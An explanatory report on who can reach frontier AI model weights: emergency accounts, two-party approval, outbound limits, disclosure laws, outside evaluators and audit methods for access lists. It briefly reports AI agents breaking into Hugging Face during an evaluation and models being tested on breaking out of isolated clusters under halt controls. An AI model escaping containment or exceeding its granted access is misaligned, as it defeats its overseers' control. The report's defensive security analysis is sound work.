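Replacing every credential at once can also lock out the people doing the work. A security team that revokes every session in the company ends its own sessions too. If new sign-ins need approval from administrators who have also lost access, nobody can get back in. Microsoft describes a similar lockout, in which every top administrator needs approval to activate their powers and no approver is active.

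Emergency accounts, the "break glass" access that RAND singled out as a risk, exist for this situation. Microsoft recommends at least two. They should use a different kind of authentication from ordinary administrator accounts, so that one failure doesn't disable both. They also shouldn't depend on any outside login service. Their security keys belong in fireproof safes at separate locations. The accounts must be exempt from any rule that could block their sign-in during an emergency.

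If a developer suspects that somebody is copying its weights, the following order might limit both the theft and the disruption:

1. Block outbound traffic from the weight stores. This stops copying over the network even while stolen tokens still work.
2. Sign in with an emergency account to confirm that it works.
3. Give new credentials to a small group of responders.
4. Revoke everyone else's access, beginning with people and programs that can reach weights or change access rules.
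5. Try the old credentials, and look for accounts and programs that nobody approved.

Blocking the network first gives the team time to do the later steps carefully, but it may interrupt service to customers if the inference servers use the same connection. A company should decide in advance who can order the block.

Emergency accounts conflict with almost every other rule for an access inventory. Microsoft says their credentials must not expire or be removed by automatic clean-up, and their administrative role should be permanent. Anyone who steals one of the security keys, and any PIN that protects it, keeps access to nearly everything until someone notices. To reduce that risk, Microsoft recommends an alert for every sign-in and a review after every use. It also recommends testing the accounts at least every 90 days and changing the combination of the safe that holds the keys when someone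 who knows it leaves.

For model weights, a developer could also prevent emergency accounts from unwrapping data keys. This would require the HSM to have its own list of administrators, because someone who controls the login service can often grant themselves any right that the service manages. The inventory entry for each emergency account should include the safe's location, the people who can open it and the date of the last test.

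## What do AI developers say about who can reach their weights?

Outsiders can't test how soon an AI developer cuts off a suspended employee's access or whether its emergency accounts can unwrap data keys, so they depend on what the company publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how an employee gets access to model weights, but their descriptions include almost no numbers.

### Anthropic's two-party control

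In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than its earlier models had. (The ASL levels are Anthropic's own and don't correspond to RAND's SL1 to SL5.) Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls the company had added. One of them is two-party control, which means that nobody gets access to weights on their own authority. For the evaluation engineer, it would work like this:

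1. She signs in with a physical security key.
2. She gives a reason for needing the weights.
3. A second person authorises the request at the time she makes it.
4. She gets access for a limited period, and it then ends automatically.

An employee who has to request access each time has none between requests, so a thief who takes over her account can't open the weights straight away. He has to make his own request, which somebody else will see. Each request also includes a holder, an approver, a purpose and an end time, which fill in much of the inventory.

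The strength of the control depends partly on how many people can approve access requests. Suppose 50 employees can request access, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of their account in a given year.

| Rule | What a thief needs | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No second party | Any one account | 39.5% |
| Any of the 50 can approve a colleague's request | Any two accounts | 8.9% |
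| Only five of the 50 can approve | An approver's account and one other | 1.8% |

These figures apply only if account thefts are independent. A phishing campaign against the whole team would make two thefts much more likely, and an attacker who broke into the approval system itself might not need the second person's account.

Anthropic doesn't say how many approvers are needed or whether they can come from the requester's own team. A teammate knows best whether the requester needs the file, but may also be the least likely to refuse. Approvers can also start approving requests out of habit, as the reviewers in Groll's study may have done. The published rule covers employees but not software, such as an inference server, which loads the weights whenever it starts without anyone writing a justification.

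People can also reach weights by changing code, as the example of the pipeline administrator showed. Anthropic said it had added extra reviews for some changes to the repositories that hold weights and security systems, and that engineers there had to sign their changes cryptographically. It was using Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. That seems sensible for minor edits, as long as someone correctly identifies which edits are minor.

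Anthropic considered its limits on outbound bandwidth the most unusual of the new controls, and called them preliminary. It aimed to set them low enough that even a thief with deep access would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and how. It thought it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

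The company didn't publish the limit, so the control is hard to judge. Depending on the limit, copying a model could take minutes or more than a week.

Some people and systems had exemptions, and Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps without saying how many there were. In an inventory, each exception would need its own entry with an owner and an end date, because a thief will look for an account that doesn't need a second approval.

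### Which insiders did the standard cover?

ASL-3 didn't promise to stop the people who go through two-party control from stealing the weights. The policy divided insiders into two kinds and covered only one:

| | Basic insider | Sophisticated insider |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process weights | Has persistent access to those systems, or can request time-limited access |
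| Example | A recruiter | The evaluation engineer |
| Covered by ASL-3 in 2025 | Yes | No |

The labels "basic" and "sophisticated" are confusing because they depend on an insider's access, not skill. An expert hacker in the sales department would be a basic insider. The evaluation engineer would be a sophisticated insider even when she has no access, because she could request it. The standard would not cover any of the 21 people in the earlier example who can reach the weight store, or anyone else entitled to request access. It also excluded insiders whom a foreign state had compromised.

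Anthropic still applied two-party control, automatic expiry and bandwidth limits to these people, but it didn't claim that those measures would be enough to stop them. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders.

Anthropic introduced this exclusion in version 2.2 of its policy, about a week before it announced that it was applying ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. He pointed out that the public didn't know what fraction of employees could get access to systems that process weights, or exactly what counted as such a system. The change was minor if only a handful of people could get access, but it removed a large part of the protection if most of the technical staff could.

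Anthropic committed in its policy to strengthening these protections as it prepared for higher security levels, and in its summary of the new measures it named more sophisticated insider threats as an area for improvement. Admitting this gap is better than claiming a protection the company doesn't have, but a working access inventory would have supplied the numerical answer to Greenblatt's question.

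A related dispute concerned the staff of cloud companies. Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and ASL-3 was supposed to withstand corporate espionage teams. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that people inside those companies might be able to extract the weights from their own machines. If so, he argued, Anthropic was probably not meeting its commitment. Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

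Anthropic had already listed what it required of partners, including multi-factor authentication, insider threat protections, audit logs and controls on who could approve access to a deployed model. Neither that list nor Clinton's reply shows how many of a partner's administrators could reach the weights. Habryka had no evidence that anyone at a cloud provider had tried to take the weights, so the dispute was about whether outsiders had enough information to believe the commitment.

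Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 with one built around regular Risk Reports, so the definitions above describe its position in 2025 and may not match its current one.

### OpenAI's AccessManager and what followed

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar process. AccessManager, a service the company built, sends each access request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. Access to storage that contains weights needs approval from more than one person and expires unless someone renews it.

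AccessManager also deals with overly broad grants. An engineer who wants one dataset may not know which of hundreds of roles to request, so she picks a general one that gives her far more access than she needs. OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest narrower roles for the resource she searched for. The engineer could reject a wrong suggestion when she made the request, and approvers could catch it later if the role required approval.

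To stop weights from leaving, OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic from its research environment except to a list of approved destinations. Unlike Anthropic's bandwidth limit, the list doesn't restrict how much data can leave. A thief could get around it by sending the weights to an approved destination he controls, such as an account with an approved storage service. A bandwidth limit would at least slow him down, so a developer would do well to have both.

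OpenAI, too, allowed exceptions if other controls made up for them, and it called exceptions vital in some cases. It introduced its list of protections for weights with "these measures may include", so it is hard to tell which applied everywhere.

That page is no longer current. OpenAI's more recent *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased weights, along with screening for employees and contractors. Only authorised staff can use the interfaces that reach the weights, and these interfaces have rate limits. The company subjects the access controls to "regular review" but doesn't say how often. Granting someone access "may be monitored and logged", which is weaker than a promise to log every grant.

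The framework describes how OpenAI meets its legal duties, so OpenAI's actual practice may be stricter. OpenAI says that its separate Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

Some of OpenAI's later announcements concern access held by AI models. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the changes that followed, including reducing standing privileges (access that is always active), removing shared services that might be vulnerable, and collecting better security logs. OpenAI had already promised on its 2024 page that grants of access to sensitive resources would expire. Either standing privileges remained elsewhere in the research environment or some had been reintroduced.

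In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described cutting its research clusters off from the internet and having its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI also said, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), that a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the output of frontier research models stops too. The 35-second figure measures how fast OpenAI can halt a model. A similar figure for how fast it can revoke a suspended employee's valid token would be useful.

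### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The 2025 frameworks of three other developers focus on how much protection a model should have, rather than how an employee gets access. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends protection roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. Readers can infer some access rules from the scale, such as limits on the number of people with access at SL3. But the framework's recommendations aren't evidence that the company has reached these levels.

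Meta's 2025 framework would limit access to a core research team if a model reached its "high" risk category, and to a "small" number of experts, which it didn't define, if the model reached "critical". xAI claimed in its August 2025 framework that its security was good enough to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information. A month earlier, KrebsOnSecurity had reported the second of the two leaked xAI keys. Neither key was reported to expose weights, so the leaks don't disprove the claim, but because xAI left exposed keys working, it can't expect outsiders to accept the claim without evidence.

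Developers often revise their frontier AI safety policies and organise them differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, notes that each policy takes a distinct approach. The policies' stated goals are easier to compare than the developers' actual controls.

### Which disclosures does the law require?

Anthropic published its 2025 account voluntarily. Since then, some disclosure has become compulsory.

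| Rule | Status | What it asks about access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure |
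| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Detailed security measures, which signatories can use to show that they comply with the Act |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Work with independent external auditors or evaluators |

SB 53 applies in full to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may redact details to protect its trade secrets, its security, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

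The law doesn't require developers to disclose how many people have access, how long a grant lasts or how long it takes to revoke one. It may even discourage them from publishing such figures, since a vaguer commitment such as "regular review" carries almost no risk. A developer that publishes a 90-day review interval breaks its own framework, and so the law, if a review happens on day 100.

Under California's SB 53, developers have to report the theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. New York's law follows California's in most respects, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

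The EU code comes much closer to describing an access inventory. Its signatories commit to keeping a secure internal register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and to watching for copying to devices the company doesn't manage. They also commit to authorising only the people and software that need access, and to auditing those authorisations at least every six months. They should limit how many people can reach the weights through an interface that lacks special protections. Signatories can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. They must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days.

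Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these measures. Meta refused to sign. It still has to comply with the AI Act, but it can show that it does in another way.

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework both as its California framework and as the public summary that the EU code requires. The framework's sections on weights follow the code's headings closely. If OpenAI follows the code's standard measure, its "regular review" happens at least every six months, but the public summary doesn't include that interval. EU regulators can therefore learn more about access to OpenAI's weights than the public can.

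### Evaluators who work inside the company

Developers also give access to outsiders who test their models. The best-known leak of a frontier model began with outside access. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and they soon appeared in full on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta could not revoke access because each approved researcher had a complete copy.

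Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to establish common terms for such access. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They use three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer has to list |
|---|---|---|
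| AL1 | Send queries and see the answers | Accounts and API keys |
| AL2 | See some internal workings, fine-tune the model, perhaps run code | The same, plus fine-tuned copies and the evaluator's tokens |
| AL3 | See everything, including weights, architecture and training data | Everything it would list for an employee with access to weights |

(The last column applies the earlier sections to these levels and isn't part of the RUSI framework.)

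Two of the seven categories of risk that Hurel and colleagues identify directly concern access records. The first is credential compromise, in which a thief obtains an evaluator's credentials. Their example is the 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot, which gave the thieves access to the Salesforce data of companies that had connected it to Drift. The second is access persistence, in which an evaluator's access still works after the evaluation has finished. Their example of this is weaker, because it concerns a folder that one of Anthropic's contractors had left open to anyone, rather than access that should have expired. They acknowledge that some of their threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents.

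They also warn that low levels of access can lead to higher ones. An AL2 evaluator who can run code on the developer's machines might find an old credential there, just as an AI agent might. It would be a mistake to leave such people out of the inventory just because their grants don't mention weights.

Evaluators with too little access can't find much, so security isn't the only consideration. The EU code commits signatories to giving evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", which Hurel and colleagues say nobody has defined. The code therefore encourages developers to let in more outsiders, but it also calls for limits on how many people can reach weights. Output-restricted interfaces would ease this conflict for some evaluations but not all, as with internal research.

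In October 2026 Anthropic went further than most of these arrangements when it announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

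METR's access doesn't fit neatly into the RUSI levels, because its team can see much of what employees see but not the architecture, which AL3 includes. The announcement and the Reuters report don't make clear whether the six can open weight files.

Anthropic is also developing two lower tiers for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is starting in the lowest tier.

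OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire may receive source code, training data and model checkpoints, depending on what each evaluation needs. A checkpoint is a file of weights, but OpenAI could let evaluators run one without letting them copy it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months.

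Narrower, temporary access is easier to account for. Every grant for a four-month project can expire when the project ends, whereas open-ended access needs regular checks. In both cases, as with contractors, the developer depends on the evaluators' employer to report departures. If one of METR's six employees resigns, METR has to tell Anthropic the same day.

Revoking access is also more delicate for evaluators than for contractors. A developer must be able to suspend an evaluator whose laptop is stolen, but it could use the same power to remove an evaluator who is about to publish something embarrassing. Reuters reports that METR had proposed transparency about limits on access. A dated log of every suspension, with the reason and the person who ordered it, would help if the evaluator had its own copy and could disclose that a suspension had happened.

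### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

The table combines the published accounts described above. Anthropic's column relies mainly on its 2025 report, and OpenAI's on its 2024 page and 2026 statements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who can reach weights | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| People who can approve access | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Approvals needed for each request | One, from a second party | More than one person; exact number undisclosed |
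| Duration of a grant | Limited; length undisclosed | Limited; length undisclosed |
| Frequency of access reviews | Undisclosed | "Regular"; interval undisclosed |
| Time to revoke a person's access | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Limit on outbound data | Bandwidth limit; rate undisclosed | Approved destinations only; list undisclosed |
| Evaluators working inside | Six from METR | Six from Apollo; other teams' sizes undisclosed |

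The only public headcounts are of outsiders. The public knows that six people from METR work inside Anthropic, but not whether 15 or 1,500 employees can reach its weights. The absence of public figures doesn't show that the companies lack them or that the figures are bad.

### Should developers publish the figures?

Publishing some security details would help thieves. A thief who knew a developer's bandwidth limit and the level of traffic that sets off an alarm could copy weights at a speed just below both. A thief who knew the date of the next search for stray copies could delete his the day before. OpenAI says it withholds details of how it detects intruders, and Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

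This argument is weaker for the figures in the table. The number of people with access doesn't reveal their names, and a foreign intelligence service can already find likely candidates through job titles and research papers. A very small number might make each person a more attractive target for bribery, but a company could give a range, such as "fewer than 50". A thief with a stolen token can often read its expiry time from the token itself. Knowing how long a company takes to revoke access would help him mainly if it took a long time, and then customers and governments would have good reason to know too.

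If a developer published the number of people who can copy its weights, outsiders could compare that number with a benchmark. A developer with 300 such people would have to explain why it was so far above SL3's limit of 20, and outsiders could tell from its yearly figures whether it was making progress. Greenblatt could also have used the number to judge how much Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders mattered.

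Companies that publish a figure might also be tempted to count narrowly. In the earlier example, a developer that counted only the names on its weight store would report 12 people, while one that counted everyone with any route to the weights would report 21, so the more careful company would look worse. Any figure would therefore need a standard definition and an independent check.

Evaluators could do the checking without publishing the details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can work and how it can frustrate readers. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR was still able to disclose the redactions and describe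 the important ones.

Access to weights should be easier to report on in this way. An evaluator could examine the full inventory and publish one sentence, such as "no more than 20 people can copy the weights, including those who can change the code that loads them". METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim in its redactions was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Knowing how many people can copy the weights would not help a rival build a better model.

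## How do auditors test these controls, and what have they found?

Before certifying a claim such as "no more than 20 people can copy the weights", an evaluator would have to check the developer's list against evidence other than the developer's word. Auditors have long checked stock and bank balances this way, and they use much the same methods to check access.

### Testing design and operation

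Auditors can test a control's design, meaning whether it would work if everyone followed it. They can also test its operation, meaning whether it did work over a period long enough to include holidays, staff shortages and mistakes.

Suppose a developer requires an administrator to disable a departing worker's account within an hour of hearing from the personnel department. To test the rule's design, an auditor reads the procedure and walks through one departure with the staff involved. She might find that nobody sends notices about contractors. To test its operation, she takes a sample of the people who left between January and June and compares the time of each notice with the time the account stopped working.

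A sensible design can fail in operation without anyone noticing. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the US tax agency, found that some users kept their access to a taxpayer data platform after losing their entitlement to use it. An IRS system should have told the team running the platform about each loss of entitlement, but the team received no notice for these users because the IRS had set up the entitlements incorrectly.

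Technology companies often cite two outside checks, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. A SOC 2 Type I report covers only the design of controls on a given date, while a Type II report also covers their operation over a period.

| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | An independent accounting firm | A certification body |
| What it attests | The controls the company described met the chosen criteria, in design and in operation | The company runs a working system for identifying security risks, choosing controls and checking them |
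| Period | Usually 3 to 12 months, already past | Usually three years, with yearly check visits |
| Who proposes the scope | The company | The company |
| What outsiders see | A detailed report, usually under a confidentiality agreement | A certificate that names the scope |

Neither certifies that nobody can steal the weights. A developer could earn both for its customer-facing service while leaving its research cluster, which holds many checkpoints, out of scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) therefore include a check that independent audits cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure.

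Even with the right scope, neither check is designed around a particular class of attacker, as RAND's levels are, so a company can follow every control it has described and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. The auditors also test samples, and a SOC 2 auditor can give a favourable opinion despite some failures if it judges them minor enough.

OpenAI lists SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification among the ways it validates its security controls. It describes a security programme that protects model weights. But its framework doesn't give the scope or results of the audits or certification, so readers can't tell whether an auditor has ever tested the controls on who can access model checkpoints.

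### Checking the list in both directions

An auditor might test 60 of the 980 credentials in the earlier example and find that every one has an approval and works as recorded. But the estimated 20 credentials that both searches missed aren't on the list, so she wouldn't find them even if she tested all 980.

An auditor has to trace entries from the access list to the live system to check that they are accurate, and trace access in the live system back to the list to check that no entries are missing.

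| Where the auditor starts | What she looks for | What she may find |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory entry | The matching grant and approval | Access that is broader than recorded |
| Grants exported from the weight store | An inventory entry for each | A grant that nobody listed |
| Hardware keys in safes, drawers and pockets | A holder and an entry for each | A spare key that still works |
| Logs of who read the weights | An entry for each account | A program or person missing from the list |
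| Training job logs | A registered model for each run | A checkpoint that nobody registered |

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that auditors take a complete inventory of models from the company's registries and check it against training job logs, model repositories and deployment pipelines. If the logs show 43 training runs that produced a model but the registry contains only 40 models, the auditor would ask about the other three runs.

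The auditor should also run the exports herself or watch someone do it. Even a careful reader can miss problems when a report leaves out part of the data, as happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Integrated Financial and Acquisition Management System Access Controls* (2026) found that all 20 users it examined had more access than they should to the department's new finance and purchasing system.

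Part of the cause was default access, which the VA gave users in addition to what they requested. One user asked for a role that showed only nonsensitive financial transactions and received three more, including one that could show sensitive details of purchases. Managers reviewed access twice a year, but their reports omitted the default roles, so they couldn't identify and remove them.

Physical tokens need the same treatment. FTC OIG's *Audit of the FTC's Controls Over the Offboarding Process* (2025) examined departures from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Staff had marked office keys as returned before receiving them in 10 of the 12 cases where the person leaving had one, and had done the same with 9 of 20 identity cards.

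Staff closed departure tasks early and tracked the missing keys elsewhere because another team used the same software to count current employees, and unfinished tasks made that team's headcount wrong. Staff have since stopped doing this. An auditor who had relied on the main record alone would have seen completed returns for keys that had not been returned.

The FTC's laptop records had a different gap. The departure records for all 20 leavers had too little information to show what equipment the agency had issued and what it had got back, so nobody could use them to tell what was missing. The FTC hadn't moved all the older records when it changed software.

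Sometimes auditors can't match people to accounts. The Washington Times (2024) reported nearly 300 cases in which investigators couldn't determine what access a former IRS contractor might still have, because the IRS couldn't identify the person's contractor number.

### How much does a clean sample prove?

Even when the list is complete, a small sample with no failures is weaker evidence than it seems. If a proportion *p* of the entries on a long list are faulty, a randomly chosen entry is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so 25 random entries are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)²⁵.

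If 11.3 per cent of the entries on a list are faulty, or about one in nine, an auditor who checks a sample of 25 has a 5 per cent chance of finding no faults. Statisticians therefore describe a clean sample of 25 as showing a failure rate of up to 11.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For a sample of *n* with no failures, the exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

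| Random sample | Failure rate could be as high as, if none fail | If one fails | Chance of a clean sample when 1% of entries are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% | 78% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 55% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 5% |

If auditors test 25 of the 980 credentials on the developer's list and find no faults, more than 100 credentials on the list could still be faulty. If they test 60 and find no faults, about 46 could still be faulty.

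Rare failures are the hardest to catch this way. TIGTA (2025) found 279 people whom the IRS listed as having left but who still had access to at least one sensitive system in July 2023, when 91,661 people had authorised access to such systems. That is about 0.3 per cent. If an auditor had drawn a random sample from a list with that failure rate, a sample of 25 would have been clean 93 per cent of the time, and one of 60 would have been clean 83 per cent of the time. She would have needed nearly 1,000 entries for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one. A program that compares every leaver with every account does the job better. (The IRS had already removed all 279 people's access to its network, so the remaining permissions were less dangerous than they sound.)

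The arithmetic also works only if the auditor chose at random. The FTC's auditors used their judgement to choose 20 of the 134 employees who left in fiscal 2024. That is a reasonable way to find problems, but the result can't be used to estimate the failure rate among the other 114. An older audit of US Citizenship and Immigration Services used a statistical sample. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, 98 of 297 leavers, or 33 per cent, still had network access. If that was a simple random sample, the rate among all leavers was probably between 28 and 38 per cent.

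Sampling makes little sense for people who can reach model weights. Suppose one of the 21 people in the earlier example should have lost access last month. An auditor who tests ten of them has a 52 per cent chance (11/21) of missing her, and one who tests 20 still has a chance of about 5 per cent. An auditor might tolerate one error in 21 (4.8 per cent) for expense claims, but it takes only one person to copy a model.

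Testing all 21 people on the list takes about three working days, at an hour each. Auditors can also test every master key, emergency account and program that can load weights, since there are few of each. Testing everyone removes sampling error, but auditors still need to look for people missing from the list.

### Planted accounts and timed drills

If few people with access to the weights left last year, an auditor can simulate a departure. The personnel department adds a fictional employee, who gets a login, a hardware key, an API key and a script to maintain. A few weeks later, the department records that the employee has resigned, and the auditor checks which of these stop working and when.

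This tests the whole chain, including the notice that starts it. Only a few people should know about the test, or the administrators may take more care than usual. The account should give access only to worthless decoy files. The auditor also needs a sealed list of everything she has planted, so that she can remove it all afterwards and not leave the company with new orphaned credentials.

An auditor could also plant a working credential that has no recorded approval and see how long the reconciliation takes to flag it. If the company says it reconciles every night and the credential is still there a week later, the process has failed.

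A timed revocation drill measures how fast the company can cut someone off. The evaluation engineer might volunteer. She signs in as usual, starts an agent and opens a session on a server. At 10.00 a.m. the security team orders her removal, while a program tries each of her credentials every ten seconds and records the last success. The results might look like this:

| Credential | Last success after the order |
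|---|---|
| Password and hardware key, for a new login | 4 minutes |
| Session in the document system | 12 minutes |
| Access token for the weight store | 58 minutes |
| SSH key on an old research server | Still working the next day |

The longest figure is the one to report, because a thief will use whichever credential lasts longest. The first three average about 25 minutes, but that average isn't useful.

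An announced drill measures only propagation and the remaining life of credentials, two of the four delays in the exposure window. To also measure how long people take to notice and decide, the auditor has to raise a realistic alert without warning, preferably at an awkward hour such as 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The company should first agree on who can stop the drill if it starts to interrupt real work.

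### Can the auditor trust the logs?

Most of these tests rely on logs, and the people under audit may be able to edit them. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable because each entry includes a hash of the previous one. If an administrator alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501.

An administrator could then recalculate entry 501 and every later entry so that the chain matches again. To guard against this, the company regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside the administrators' control, such as the auditor. If she receives one every midnight, she can later recalculate the chain and detect any change to the entries that preceded the latest hash. An intruder who breaks in at noon can still rewrite that morning's entries undetected, so a weight store would do better to send a hash every few minutes.

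The chain can't reveal an event that no system recorded, and it doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the log. In its audit of the data platform, TIGTA asked for evidence that someone was monitoring the privileged accounts, and the IRS couldn't provide any. TIGTA also found that one of these accounts had logged in without approval because of an administrative error. The IRS added a monitoring dashboard in October 2025.

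### What government auditors have found

AI developers don't publish results from audits like these, but US government auditors do. The most recent large case concerns Customs and Border Protection (CBP). *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) gives failure rates from the DHS inspector general's samples, but not the sample sizes. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports on an IRS programme that let employees use their own devices for work.

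| Audit | What the auditors tested | What they found | Delay | Agency's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBP, 2026, reported by Jamison | Samples of accounts that belonged to departed employees and contractors | 20% of employee and 15% of contractor accounts not disabled promptly | Lengths not reported | Agreed with all 12 recommendations |
| IRS data platform, 2026, by TIGTA | All 14 approved privileged accounts | None in the required management system | Known since January 2024 | Agreed with all four recommendations |
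| IRS own-device programme, reported by MeriTalk | 52 users who left from February to July 2025 | 23 (44%) kept access to the programme | About two to eight months | Removed access the day after the auditors' alert |
| FTC, 2025, by FTC OIG | 20 of 134 leavers; 13 of the 20 had accounts with Westlaw, a legal database | 5 of the 13 Westlaw accounts (38%) ended late | 8 to 59 days, including one late court-records account | Agreed to appoint a single coordinator and write procedures |

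These percentages aren't a sound basis for ranking the agencies. Closing a Westlaw account late costs the FTC money but may expose little information, while a privileged IRS account can change how a system that holds tax records works. The agencies also had different deadlines, and the auditors chose their samples differently.

In several cases the auditors found no sign of harm. None of the 23 former IRS employees had used the agency's network after leaving, according to evidence from IRS officials. The FTC's auditors found no security incidents. Some people did log in to the IRS data platform after losing their entitlement, and they could reach datasets including one with more than 360 million individual taxpayer records. TIGTA's review of the access logs found no unauthorised access to those records. Most people who keep access by mistake evidently do nothing with it, but a developer can't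 rely on that to protect model weights.

Backup controls caught some of the failures. The IRS platform team found the same users in its own review of accounts and removed them immediately. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency, an earlier audit found 263 accounts that the agency hadn't disabled promptly. HSToday reports that backup controls, such as an automatic cut-off for inactive accounts, dealt with 214 of them (81 per cent). Neither the main procedure nor the backup controls stopped the other 49 in time.

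A backup control can also be slow, especially when another organisation has to carry it out. IRS rules require the agency to disable an account after 90 days without use, but it can't do this itself because the Treasury Department hosts the platform. The Treasury disables inactive accounts only once a month, and removal takes another two weeks, so an unused account could stay open for about four and a half months. TIGTA found four accounts that had passed the 90-day limit. An AI developer whose weights are in a partner's cloud could have the same problem, so its auditor should also time the partner's part of the process.

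The findings about privileged access are more worrying than those about leavers. FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* reports that every user of CBP's network, more than 76,000 people, had access to a highly privileged service account. Any of them could have changed passwords and permissions or taken over accounts with access to sensitive data. Auditors also found more than 100 ways for users to gain administrators' powers. Similar indirect routes, on a much smaller scale, raised the earlier count of weight holders from 12 to 21.

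CBP couldn't identify all its privileged accounts, so a sample from its own list would have been a poor test. The auditors also ran technical assessments and penetration tests, in which they try to break in as an attacker would. They identified excessive privileges, which CBP blamed on human error and difficulty tracking changes to access over time. CBP revoked those privileges and ran a scan that found no other similar misconfiguration. The auditors closed one recommendation as a result, but they still wanted proof that CBP had analysed the 100-plus paths.

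Access granted in a hurry can also go wrong. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined how the Treasury's payments bureau had handled staff from the Department of Government Efficiency in early 2025. In preliminary results, GAO found that the bureau had put in place 5 of the 14 controls that GAO selected for testing. One employee with permission to view three payment systems had accidentally received temporary rights to change and delete data in one of them. GAO found no evidence that any data had changed.

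Older audits suggest that these problems aren't new. Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE's access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023) reported that 159 of 190 people who had left US Immigration and Customs Enforcement still had access after their last day, 25 of them for at least 45 days. The CBP figures from 2026 are better, but they don't show improvement over time because the two audits covered different agencies and may have defined lateness differently.

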